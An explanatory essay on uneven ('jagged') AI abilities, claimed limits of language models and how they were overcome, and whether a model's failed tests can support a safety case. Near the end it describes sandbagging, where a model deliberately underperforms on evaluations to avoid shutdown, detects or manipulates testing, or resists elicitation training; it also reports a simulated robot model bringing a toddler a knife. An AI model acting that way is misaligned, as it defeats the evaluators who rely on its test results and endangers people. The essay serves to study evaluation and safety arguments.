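A model's average score depends heavily on which tasks a test includes. GPT-6 Astra briefly led specialised robot models on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. But Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra's lead came from tasks that mainly required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. Astra was poor at precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack, and specialised models did better on them. It also had to stop for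 seconds at a time to work out its next movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

A model that behaves well in text can still be dangerous if it misjudges its surroundings. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but when controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. It does show that a good answer in text is weak evidence that a model will control a robot safely.

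### Jagged intelligence

This mixture of strengths and weaknesses is usually called *jagged intelligence*. A model may solve a problem that is hard for people and fail at one that is easy. Dell'Acqua and colleagues described the irregular boundary between what AI can and can't do as a "jagged frontier" in 2023, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has written about jagged intelligence in the Yale Review.

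Hans Moravec made a similar, older observation about robots. *Moravec's paradox*, according to Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels*, is that robots are good at many things people find hard and bad at things people find intuitively easy. Both ideas describe a pattern but don't by themselves explain it.

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, demonstrates one possible cause with a small transformer. He trained it from scratch on solutions to a million random boards of the 15-puzzle, the four-by-four version of the 8-puzzle. He wrote each solution as 16 tokens for the starting board, followed by one for each tile moved. The trained model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards.

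Bhatia next gave his model a board that was one move from solved. It made a few moves, then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

His explanation is that easy boards are extremely rare among random ones. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million boards most likely contained none. Every solution in the training data still passed through nearly finished boards, so the model had practised the last move a million times, but always after a long series of earlier moves and never with the nearly finished board written out at the start. It had evidently not learned a rule that works for any board, whether given at the start or reached through earlier moves.

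The *reversal curse* is a similar failure in language. Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on "A is B" often could not answer a question that required "B is A". GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but correctly named the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. Models could reverse a statement that was in the prompt, so the problem lay in how they learned facts during training rather than in their ability to reverse a statement. These figures come from 2023 models and don't show how often models in late 2026 make the same error.

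Training data could also explain some of the robot results, since the web contains far more text about making coffee than records of the joint movements involved. Bhatia could check his explanation because he knew everything his model was trained on. Outsiders can't do that with a commercial model, and they can too easily attribute any failure afterwards to gaps in the training data.

Researchers can test this explanation. If it is right, practice on a task should remove the failure there but may leave it in place on similar tasks. One robot's results fit the first half of that prediction. The French company Gobano claims that its purpose-built robot folded towels for 18 hours with a success rate of 99.5%, at 68% of a human worker's pace. Those results don't show whether the robot could fold a shirt.

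Missing data explains less about why models answer inconsistently. A model that answers a question correctly in three runs and wrongly in the fourth has learned enough to answer it. Bhatia's model always chose its most probable move, so it would repeat the same mistake every time. Chatbots usually pick among several likely tokens, and a small difference early in an answer can change the result.

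## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below compares fifteen of the failures described so far. In the second column, "current" marks a claim about the models available at the time, "trend" a claim that larger models would fail too, and "kind" a claim that models of this kind have a built-in weakness.

| Failure | Claim | Fell | Months | Means | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
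| MATH problems, 40% mark | March 2021, trend | June 2022 | 15 | Targeted training, chain of thought, inference compute, some pretraining scale | Little on this test |
| Planning in Blocksworld | Mid-2022, kind | September 2024 | about 27 | Reinforcement learning, inference compute | Finding the shortest plan |
| Eleven prize tasks on which larger models did worse | 2022, trend | Partly, March 2023 | under 12 | Mostly pretraining scale | Memo Trap and others; newest scores are GPT-4's |
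| BIG-Bench Hard | Late 2022, current | By early 2025 | about 28 | Several at once | Unclear for single tasks |
| Long multiplication | Mid-2023, kind | August 2025 | about 27 | Reinforcement learning, inference compute | Products given at once |
| Reversing a learned fact | 2023, current | Unknown | – | – | Newest scores are from 2023 |
| Counting letters | 2024, kind | 2024 | 0 | Chain of thought | Quick answers, some words |
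| ARC-AGI-1, 80% mark | June 2024, kind | December 2024 | 6 | Reinforcement learning, inference compute, some targeted training | Answers without reasoning |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025, trend | July 2026 | 16 | Reinforcement learning, inference compute, perhaps targeted training | Little on this test |
| Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing | June 2025, kind | Not shown | – | – | Eight disks, three pairs |
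| Sliding tiles | 2025, current | No | – | – | Best score 30% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026, trend | September 2026 | 5 | New model, harness with memory | 62.7% on the standard harness |
| Long sums answered at once | 2026, trend | No | – | – | Carries and columns |
| Easy questions about pictures | 2026, current | No | – | – | Overlooked and miscounted objects |
| Complete jobs with a robot | November 2026, current | No | – | – | All 16 jobs |

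Whether some of these failures have been overcome is a judgement call. GPT-5 passed a different multiplication test from the one behind the original claim, and GPT-6 Astra beat ARC-AGI-3 only with its developer's memory features. How long a failure lasted also depends on the starting date. ARC-AGI-1 was beaten six months after Chollet's interview with Patel, but more than four years after GPT-3 scored zero on it.

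The wording of a claim also affects whether a test result can settle it. According to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, Chollet held that the current approach was fundamentally incapable of general reasoning. No puzzle score can settle a claim that broad, but a score could show whether he was right to doubt that a language model would reach 80% within a year.

### How the failures fell

Eight of the fifteen failures were fully overcome, four of them within 15 months of the claim. Larger pretraining alone explains few of these successes, and was the main cause only for some of the prize tasks, such as judging a bet by its odds. It added little on MATH. Reinforcement learning and inference compute seem to have been decisive in Blocksworld, multiplication and the first two ARC tests. Tool use is not among the causes because most of the tests excluded it.

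Average accuracy usually recovers before reliability does, and part of the reason is arithmetic. A model that is right 90% of the time has a good average. To get 16 answers in a row right 90% of the time, with independent errors, it needs an accuracy of

$$0.9^{1/16} \approx 99.3\%,$$

so its error rate has to fall another 15-fold. (The gap is smaller if the errors cluster in a few questions, as they did on Humanity's First Exam.) Every fall in the table is a rise in average accuracy, so even those rows don't show that a user can depend on the model every time.

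Even after models overcome a failure, they tend to fail on longer or altered versions of the task. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, nearly mastered ordinary Blocksworld but did much worse on longer and disguised problems. Later models can overcome these failures too, as they did after 16 months with ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC-AGI-1.

Some of the newest tests use pictures instead of text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 image questions that people answer easily, such as how many eggs three trays can hold, and reports consistent weaknesses in current models.

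### Predicting the next failure from the record

Of the eight limits in the table that were claimed before 2025, six have been fully overcome. This share may overstate the chance that the next claimed limit will be overcome, because these are famous cases, and a failure may have become famous partly because it was later overcome.

Suppose researchers had claimed 40 lasting failures, and 20 of them fell. If people remember 60% of the failures that fell and 20% of those that did not, they remember 12 of the first group and 4 of the second. The remembered record then shows that 12 out of 16 fell, or 75%, although the true share is 50%. In general, if a share *f* of the failures fell, and people are *r* times as likely to remember those, the remembered share is

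$$\frac{rf}{rf + (1-f)}.$$

The 75% in the table could therefore also come from a true rate of 50%, if *r* is 3. Nobody has measured *r*, and it could be below 1, because users keep running into the failures that remain. If people were twice as likely to remember those failures as the ones that were overcome, a true rate of 50% would look like 33%.

People can forget correct claims about a method's limits once researchers abandon the method. Carlini mentions expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, and support vector machines, an older way of sorting data into classes. Both ran into limits, as some people had predicted, but those predictions rarely appear in arguments about language models.

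The age of a claim distorts the comparison in another way. Only two of the seven failures from 2025 and 2026 have been overcome, but none of the seven is yet 28 months old, the longest that any of the overcome failures lasted. The recent failures may prove no more durable than the earlier ones.

Reasoning models overcame the failures on Blocksworld, long multiplication and the first two ARC tests, so these four successes are largely the result of one invention and are not independent of each other. They are good evidence that reinforcement learning on chains of thought helps with many kinds of problem, but much weaker evidence that researchers will find another invention when they need one.

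#### What an unbiased record would need

Choosing questions because models fail them can make models seem to improve later when they have not. According to Texas A&M University (2026), Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, excluded every question that any of the leading models tested on it answered correctly. Suppose five models each have a 30% chance of answering some question. There is a 17% chance that all five miss it, in which case it enters the exam. If the same models try it again, each still has a 30% chance, so the average score on such questions rises from zero to 30% without any progress. *HumanSightBench* takes the better approach of establishing that people can solve a task, independently of how models do on it.

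An unbiased record of claimed limits would start with a rule for collecting them, such as including every paper at a given conference that predicts a lasting failure. Researchers would write down the pass mark and the kind of system each claim covers before the results came in. After a fixed time, such as three years, they would try to rerun every test, including those no longer discussed, and report separately any they could not run.

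Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a procedure in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, though they studied benchmarks rather than claims. They collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers, added widely cited ones from the research literature, and used written criteria to narrow the set to 60. Nearly half of these were *saturated*, meaning they no longer separated the best models. The sample is still biased, because a benchmark from the developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, and developers may stop reporting tests that make their models look bad. It also excludes all tests with images, where many of the remaining failures are.

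Saturation isn't the same as a fall, either. Akhtar and colleagues take the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$, divide it by the expected statistical error of that gap, and convert the result *R* into an index:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

Akhtar and colleagues compute the error as if a test had the square root of its number of questions, so that very large tests don't dominate. On a test of 10,000 questions where the top five models score between 38% and 40%, *R* is about 0.29 and *S* is 0.92, which counts as very high saturation even though all five models get most of the questions wrong. They call this stagnation and warn that a new kind of model may end it. So "nearly half" cannot replace the 75% as an estimate of how often failures are overcome.

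### The case against general claims

In June 2025, LawrenceC argued in *Beware General Claims about 'Generalizable Reasoning Capabilities' (of Modern AI Systems)* that claims about the fundamental limits of neural networks have a poor history. He was responding to Apple's puzzle paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, and to Gary Marcus's praise of it, and he described the paper as the latest in 60 years of such claims. In his account, these arguments usually grant that the networks do impressive things, show that they fail in a simplified setting, and conclude that the impressive results are an illusion.

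His oldest example is a proof from the late 1960s by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert about networks with a single layer. Such a network cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single-layer unit multiplies the inputs by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and answers "true" if the sum exceeds a threshold θ. To get all four cases right it would need

$$0 \le \theta, \quad w_1 > \theta, \quad w_2 > \theta, \quad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta.$$

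The second and third conditions give $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, which contradicts the last condition. The proof is still valid, but it does not apply to the networks with more layers that people went on to build.

LawrenceC also objects to treating reasoning as something a system either has or lacks. He writes that he could not list the 1,023 moves for ten disks by hand without a mistake and would write a program instead, as the models can. People rely on learned rules of thumb too, so he cares about how far a model's rules of thumb carry over to useful work.

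He accepts that limits may exist, but thinks a convincing case for one must rest on a strong trend or an applicable theorem, address the abilities that make people optimistic, and explain why researchers' efforts won't remove the limit. He suggests three candidates: shortages of computation and training data, sensitivity to the wording of a prompt, and unreliable answers.

Those requirements are the best part of the essay. Its historical argument is weaker. LawrenceC says he listed the examples off the top of his head, and selection distorts lists made from memory. Optimists have a poor record as well. Carlini quotes Minsky's promise in the 1970s of a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Critics can accurately cite failed promises, and optimists can accurately cite limits that were later overcome, without counting the cases on the other side.

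### Did new methods do the work?

Critics can answer that new methods overcame the failures, so their doubts about scale were right. Marcus wrote in Fortune (2025) that he first raised his doubts in March 2022, in the article "Deep learning is hitting a wall".

The causes listed in the table mostly support the critics' view. GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model without the reasoning training of o1 and o3, also supports it. *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) reports that the model cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o but brought no substantial gains in mathematics or science.

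But the title of Marcus's article referred to deep learning, not pretraining, and the systems that overcame the failures in the table were still deep neural networks. The reply works for narrow claims, such as the claim that larger versions of GPT-2 would not solve MATH, but not for the claim that language models cannot plan. It also doesn't address LawrenceC's main point, since he credits past progress to scale and researchers' effort together. Someone who wants to know whether a failure will last has to consider everything developers might try.

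The dispute over Tower of Hanoi is partly about whether to judge the model alone or with its tools. LawrenceC asks why the test should exclude the code interpreter that chatbots already have. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also attribute the apparent limit to the experimental set-up, and in their subtitle they call it an "agentic gap". Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, maintains that the replies fall short. He writes in Communications of the ACM that he would not want to entrust global infrastructure to a system that can't do arithmetic.

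A model with a code interpreter can do that arithmetic, so his worry about infrastructure is a weak argument against the complete system. His claim about the model alone still holds for the eight-disk puzzle.

### Did developers train for the tests?

*Line Goes Up?* (2025) makes a different objection, that contamination and development steered by benchmark scores can raise results without improving a model's general reasoning. This plausibly explains part of the rise on MATH and the ARC tests, where developers trained on the practice problems or may have produced similar ones. It explains little about multiplication, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ordered pairs of nine-digit numbers, far too many to memorise, and GPT-5 did well only when it had room to reason. Letter counting is an even clearer exception, because GPT-4o needed no new training to pass. The successes on renamed planning tasks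 are also hard to explain this way.

Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping test data private did little to prevent saturation, which suggests that leaked questions are not the main cause. But their evidence is thin, as only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. The possibility of leaks therefore doesn't discredit most of the cases where models overcame a failure, but it makes some of them weaker evidence of general progress.

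### Are some limits real?

Coveney and Succi argue from scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and computation. In simplified form,

$$\varepsilon = \left(\frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{-\alpha},$$

where ε is the error, *N* the amount of the resource and $N_c$ a constant. To cut the error tenfold, one has to multiply the resource by $10^{1/\alpha}$. For Monte Carlo simulation, a standard method that estimates results from random samples, α is 1/2, so this takes 100 times as much. For language models, Coveney and Succi use a generous value of 0.1, which gives ten billion times as much. With the published exponent for computation, 0.05, the factor is 10²⁰.

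They conclude that scaling cannot make language models reliable enough for science at any reasonable cost. They also suggest why α is so small: the property that lets these networks learn complex patterns may also produce frequent extreme errors. They offer no experiment that tests this hypothesis on a language model. They think the returns from scaling are already too small to be sustainable but, despite the paper's title, they don't claim that models have hit a wall in the strict sense, where more resources would make the results worse.

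The calculation is correct, but the error it uses is the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that loss is not the same as answer quality and that they left out reasoning models, and both points matter for the table.

GPT-5's multiplication scores show how much. At its highest reasoning setting it used 417 times as many tokens as at its lowest, and its error rate fell from 85.8% to 2.2%, or 39-fold. That corresponds to

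$$\alpha = \frac{\ln 39}{\ln 417} \approx 0.6.$$

With an α of 0.1, the same increase would have cut the error by a factor of only 1.8. Two scores on one task don't establish a scaling law, and the gain also depended on earlier reinforcement learning. Still, the poor returns on pretraining did not carry over to this use of computation. Coveney and Succi give a good reason to doubt that pretraining alone will remove the remaining failures, but their argument does not extend to the methods that removed most of the earlier ones.

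#### Limits set by the task

Another kind of limit depends on the task and not on the model. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a *reliability ceiling* as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can remove:

$$R^* = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before the model reads the input, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a user wants to book one of four equally likely meeting rooms, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and the request only narrows the choice to two, which leaves 1 bit. The ceiling is then 0.5, however large the model is. If the model can look up the missing detail in a calendar, the ceiling rises to 1.

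Majumdar distinguishes missing information that someone could supply, as in this example, from matters of taste, which have no single right answer and leave uncertainty that no model can remove. As evidence, he notes that the best models have similar scores well below full marks on most writing benchmarks, while the top scores are near perfect on mathematics benchmarks where the best models score similarly. This fits his theory but doesn't prove it, because models can also have similar low scores when they share a current weakness, as Akhtar and colleagues warn.

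The prompt fully determines the right answer in arithmetic, letter counting and planning. Majumdar's ceiling for those tasks is therefore 1, which gives no reason to expect the failures to last but doesn't predict when they will end. The permanent limits in his theory apply to tasks such as creative writing, which rarely come up in disputes over what AI cannot do because nobody can mark the answers objectively.

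### Which features would have predicted a fall

Several features that seemed important when people made these claims would have been poor guides to whether a failure would last. The strongest claims, about models of a certain kind, proved wrong in four cases out of five, compared with one in five for claims about current models. Most claims about current models are recent, so this doesn't show that strong claims are more likely to be wrong. Slow improvement with model size was not a reliable sign either, since MATH, letter counting and ARC-AGI-1 all improved slowly before the failures were overcome. A starting score near zero was no better a sign, as both later ARC tests began below 5%.

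A remedy that already worked on a small scale would have been a more informative sign. In at least four of the eight cases, there was evidence of one by the time of the claim or soon afterwards: extra mathematical training for MATH, chain-of-thought prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning before the answer for letter counting, and test-time training for ARC-AGI-1. Anyone relying on this sign would have been wrong about long multiplication, because scratchpads had not helped on larger problems.

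Automatic checking should help too, because developers can then generate practice problems and reward correct answers without human markers. The table can't be used to confirm this, since researchers could check the answers in every row, including those where models still fail. The form of the input separates the overcome failures from the open ones somewhat better. All eight overcome failures involved text or simple grids, whereas two of the open ones require a model to interpret pictures or a physical scene. However, those two claims are also among the newest.

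Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and test size predicted saturation, and that benchmarks curated by experts lasted longer. The link with size is hard to interpret because size is part of their formula. The groups they compared by curation method also differed in age, so the expert-curated benchmarks may have lasted longer partly because they were newer.

On this evidence, models look more likely to overcome their failures soon on long sums and Tower of Hanoi than on easy questions about pictures. A program can check every step of the first two, and reasoning has already fixed similar errors elsewhere. Extra reasoning has helped much less with pictures, and no comparable remedy has appeared yet. Rerunning the same three tests in late 2028 would show whether these features help predict which failures models will overcome.

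## Present failures as an argument that a model is safe

A developer can argue that a language model is safe to deploy because it can't do a harmful task, such as breaking into a power company's network. This *inability argument* holds only as long as the failure lasts, so the record of failures that models later overcame is directly relevant to it.

### From a failed test to a claim of safety

In aviation, nuclear power and several other industries, companies write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how AI developers could do the same. It compares a dangerous AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. One could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is in jail, or because he doesn't steal. An inability argument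 is like saying the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant and couldn't steal it.

It therefore has to hold even if the developer removes every safeguard. Clymer and colleagues build it in six steps:

1. A *red team*, a group that looks for ways to do harm, lists the strategies that a user or the model itself could follow to cause a catastrophe.
2. The red team designs *proxy tasks*, harmless tests that any model able to carry out those strategies would pass.
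3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer trains it on human demonstrations of them.
4. That training reliably brings out what the model can do.
5. The model will go on failing throughout the *deployment window*, the period that the safety case covers.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with real attackers and the AI systems themselves.

Only step 3 is a test result. The other steps are judgements about what that result means. Clymer and colleagues warn that step 6 is hard to justify because a red team will always miss some strategies.

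*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) applies these steps to cyber attacks. It starts from an attacker, a method and a target, for example a person with some technical background but no expertise who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver finds a string of characters hidden in a computer system. To set the pass mark, testers measure how well non-experts and cybersecurity apprentices, who are one level up, do without the model. If the model can't bring a non-expert up to the apprentice's score, the developer concludes that it can't raise a non-expert to apprentice level in a real attack either.

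This covers known methods of attack. Nobody can write a proxy task for a method nobody has thought of, so for unknown methods Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline.

The inference from the proxy to the real task works only if every model that can do the harm can also pass the proxy. This is hard to guarantee because models' abilities are uneven. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest harmful scenarios because, they argue, a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. But what is easy for people isn't always easy for a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed almost completely at sliding-tile puzzles but solved many competition planning tasks. Anyone using the puzzles as a proxy for planning would have badly underestimated the model.

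### Where developers rely on it

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers mostly relied, explicitly or implicitly, on inability arguments to show that their current systems were safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched a possible safety case for such a system, following the developers' own frameworks. Its main claim was that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, and the evidence was that the system stayed below a series of capability "red lines". According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute has since built templates directly on the categories of Clymer and colleagues.

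Anthropic built this argument into its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, released in September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards for the next level in place before a model reached it. Until then, the policy did not require those safeguards because the model lacked the capabilities that called for them.

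Because a test can underestimate a model, Anthropic set low pass marks as a safety buffer. Davidson, Denain and colleagues report in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated the danger threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks. A model could therefore cross the threshold with an average success rate of 5%. In version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic also said that if a model needed stronger safeguards before they were ready, the company would act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime.

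Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced much of this with regular Risk Reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, says the company can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It calls instead for a strong argument that the risk is under control. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The company no longer promises to pause regardless of what its competitors do, but says it will delay development as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model.

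Under the new policy, developers can still cite a model's inability as evidence that it is safe, mostly at an early stage. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them. While that risk is "merely plausible", the case for safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk grows, Anthropic expects developers to add monitoring, restrictions on what the model can access, and evidence about how it tends to behave. The policy already relies on safeguards to stop models from helping with known chemical and biological weapons.

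The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on, and that the new design rests on flexibility. That flexibility makes the inability argument in particular harder for outsiders to check. Outsiders who see the scores can tell whether a model has reached a fixed pass mark, even a badly chosen one, but they can't check in the same way whether an argument is strong.

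### How a failed test can mislead

The most common problem is weak elicitation. A tester who gave GPT-5 long multiplications only on its lowest reasoning setting would have reported that it couldn't do them, when any customer could have fixed this by raising the setting.

Goemans and colleagues say testers should match their elicitation effort to the attacker's skill. Limited elicitation may be enough for a threat from unskilled people. For skilled attackers, testers should try the best known prompts, tools, agent software and extra training, and continue until they see no more avoidable failures and further work brings little gain. Even this may fall short of what a government could do, since a government might train the model on a private collection of software flaws.

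Training on demonstrations is the main check against hidden ability, but it can fail too. Clymer and colleagues note that the model may be able to do the task by a method the demonstrations don't show, or that the demonstrations may be too few or too similar.

Goemans and colleagues also point out that commercial pressure to release a model could lead evaluators to choose tasks it does badly. Benchmark designers choose such tasks too, to leave room for progress, but in a safety evaluation, that choice would make a dangerous model look safe. Clymer and colleagues suggest a process similar to a trial, in which independent experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and regulators weigh it against the developer's safety case.

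#### Gains without a new model

A model can improve after the test even if nobody trains a new one. Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques such as giving a model tools, prompting it to reason step by step, or generating many answers and choosing among them. To compare these, they estimated how much more training computation a model would have needed to reach the same score without the technique. If a model trained with computation *C* and given the technique does as well as an unaided model trained with *C′*, the technique's *compute-equivalent gain* is

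$$\frac{C'}{C}.$$

Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training computation. Most of the techniques in the review improved performance by as much as training with more than 5 times the computation would, and some by as much as training with more than 20 times. The extra training typically took less than 1% of the original computation.

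These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and researchers tend to publish the comparisons that make their techniques look good. A large gain may also mean only that more training computation does little for that task. Combining techniques probably adds less than the sum of their separate gains. But much stronger models have since improved in the same way. Gemini 3 Pro gained from Poetiq's refinement loop, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained from two memory settings.

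Davidson and colleagues conclude that developers should treat a dangerous-capability score as a lower bound. The margin they should leave above it depends partly on whether they can still withdraw the model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for new techniques and restrict access. If it publishes the parameters, anyone can copy the model and keep improving it indefinitely.

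#### Deliberate failure and new models

A capable model might also do badly on a test on purpose, for instance to avoid being shut down. Researchers call this *sandbagging*. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models of the time were very unlikely to be able to do this. By July 2026, Anthropic's policy referred to a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Training a model on demonstrations offers some protection, because it may bring out an ability the model is hiding. Clymer and colleagues warn that a sufficiently advanced model might resist such training, so this check becomes less certain as models improve.

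An argument that one model is safe because it can't do something doesn't carry over to its successor. Some failures that people thought were lasting disappeared within about six months, so a developer has to repeat the tests for each substantially stronger model.

### Repeated attempts and lead time

Two calculations show how much the argument depends on assumptions about the attacker. Both use illustrative numbers, not estimates for any real model.

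Suppose that a model carries out a certain attack successfully in 5% of attempts. A tester who runs it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no success at all, and may report that the model can't do it. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

This assumes that the success rate stays the same, that the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, and that failed attempts have no consequences. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting the defenders and ending the campaign, the probability drops to about 34%. It matters even more whether the attempts are independent. The 5% might mean that the model always succeeds against one network in 20 and never against the others. In that case, 50 attempts on the same network are no better than one, though an attacker who doesn't care which network he breaks into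 can try 50 different ones.

A model that succeeds on about 0.1% of attempts has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. To be 95% confident that the success rate is that low, testers would need to see roughly 2,900 failures in a row. They can do that with short questions that a program marks, but hardly with tasks that take hours.

AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022, generates many candidate programs and discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement. Davidson and colleagues found that its 300-million-parameter version did better with a million candidates per problem than a 9-billion-parameter version with a thousand, although the larger one had taken about 100 times as much computation to train. An attacker who can see whether an attack has worked can filter repeated attempts in a similar way.

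The other calculation concerns time. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in the working time of a skilled person, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If a harmful task takes a person $H_{\text{task}}$ hours, the model's horizon is $H_{\text{model}}$ hours, and the horizon doubles every *D* months, the margin is

$$D \log_2\!\left(\frac{H_{\text{task}}}{H_{\text{model}}}\right).$$

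If a harmful task takes 64 hours and a model's horizon is 16 hours, the horizon must double twice to reach the task's length, which takes about eight months at a doubling time of four months. This assumes that the trend continues, that the harmful task resembles the tasks used to measure the horizon, and that the estimate of its length is correct. If the task actually takes 32 hours, the margin is four months. A new technique applied to the existing model could shorten it further.

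A developer can compare the margin with its review schedule. If reviews are six months apart and the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2.8 between reviews. For a model with a horizon of 16 hours, the safety argument would therefore hold until the next review only if every harmful task took at least 45 hours.

The eight months also depend on setting the required success rate at 50%, and an attacker with many attempts doesn't need a rate that high. Suppose the model is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work. If it completes half of all 16-hour tasks, it will complete a 64-hour task with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and in 50 independent attempts it will succeed at least once with probability 96%. Under those assumptions, no margin is left. The constant failure rate is a simplification, and the errors on everyday questions and robot jobs were clustered. Still,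 a developer who quotes a lead time should say how many attempts it allows for.

### Misuse and accidents

An attacker can discard failed attempts and keep the one that works, so the relevant measure for misuse is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The risk of accidents depends on a model's worst attempts, so the relevant measure there is pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

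Errors can lower the risk of misuse while raising the risk of accidents. A model that writes faulty code is less useful to an intruder but more dangerous to a hospital that runs the code. The argument that a model is safe because it lacks ability addresses harm that takes skill, whether a criminal or the model initiates it. It doesn't rule out accidents, because a model needs little skill to delete the wrong database or to bring a toddler a knife, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did in simulation.

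#### The Hot Mess of AI

How a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next matters for both risks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting the error into two parts. *Bias* is the part that stays the same when the model tries again, and *variance* is the part that changes:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

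One of their experiments used programming tasks with automatic tests, which makes the measure easy to interpret. If a model's code passes a given test with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Added up over many tests, the error-incoherence is

$$\frac{\sum p(1-p)}{\sum (1-p)},$$

which is the chance that a new attempt would pass a test the model has just failed.

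Suppose one model never passes test A and passes test B 80% of the time, while another passes each test 40% of the time. Both average 40%, but the first has an error-incoherence of 13% and the second has one of 40%. An attacker who needed the model to pass test A would never succeed with the first, however many times they tried, but would soon succeed with the second.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their errors varied. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their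 errors were less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

They conclude that advanced AI systems working on complex tasks are more likely to fail unpredictably, as in an industrial accident, than to steadily pursue a wrong goal. This is reasonable for the tasks they tested, which had clear right answers. They acknowledge that a badly specified goal could still become the main source of error as models improve. Error-incoherence is only a share of the error, so it can rise while the number of errors falls, and a rise doesn't show that accidents will become more common.

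The experiments did not include harmful tasks, but if the findings also hold for those tasks, they weaken inability arguments. Another attempt would be more likely to fix a failure on a long, hard task, so such a failure would be weaker evidence that the model can't do the task.

Repetition also helps attackers more than careful users. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers to a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. But they point out that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and start again.

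### What can be said for inability arguments

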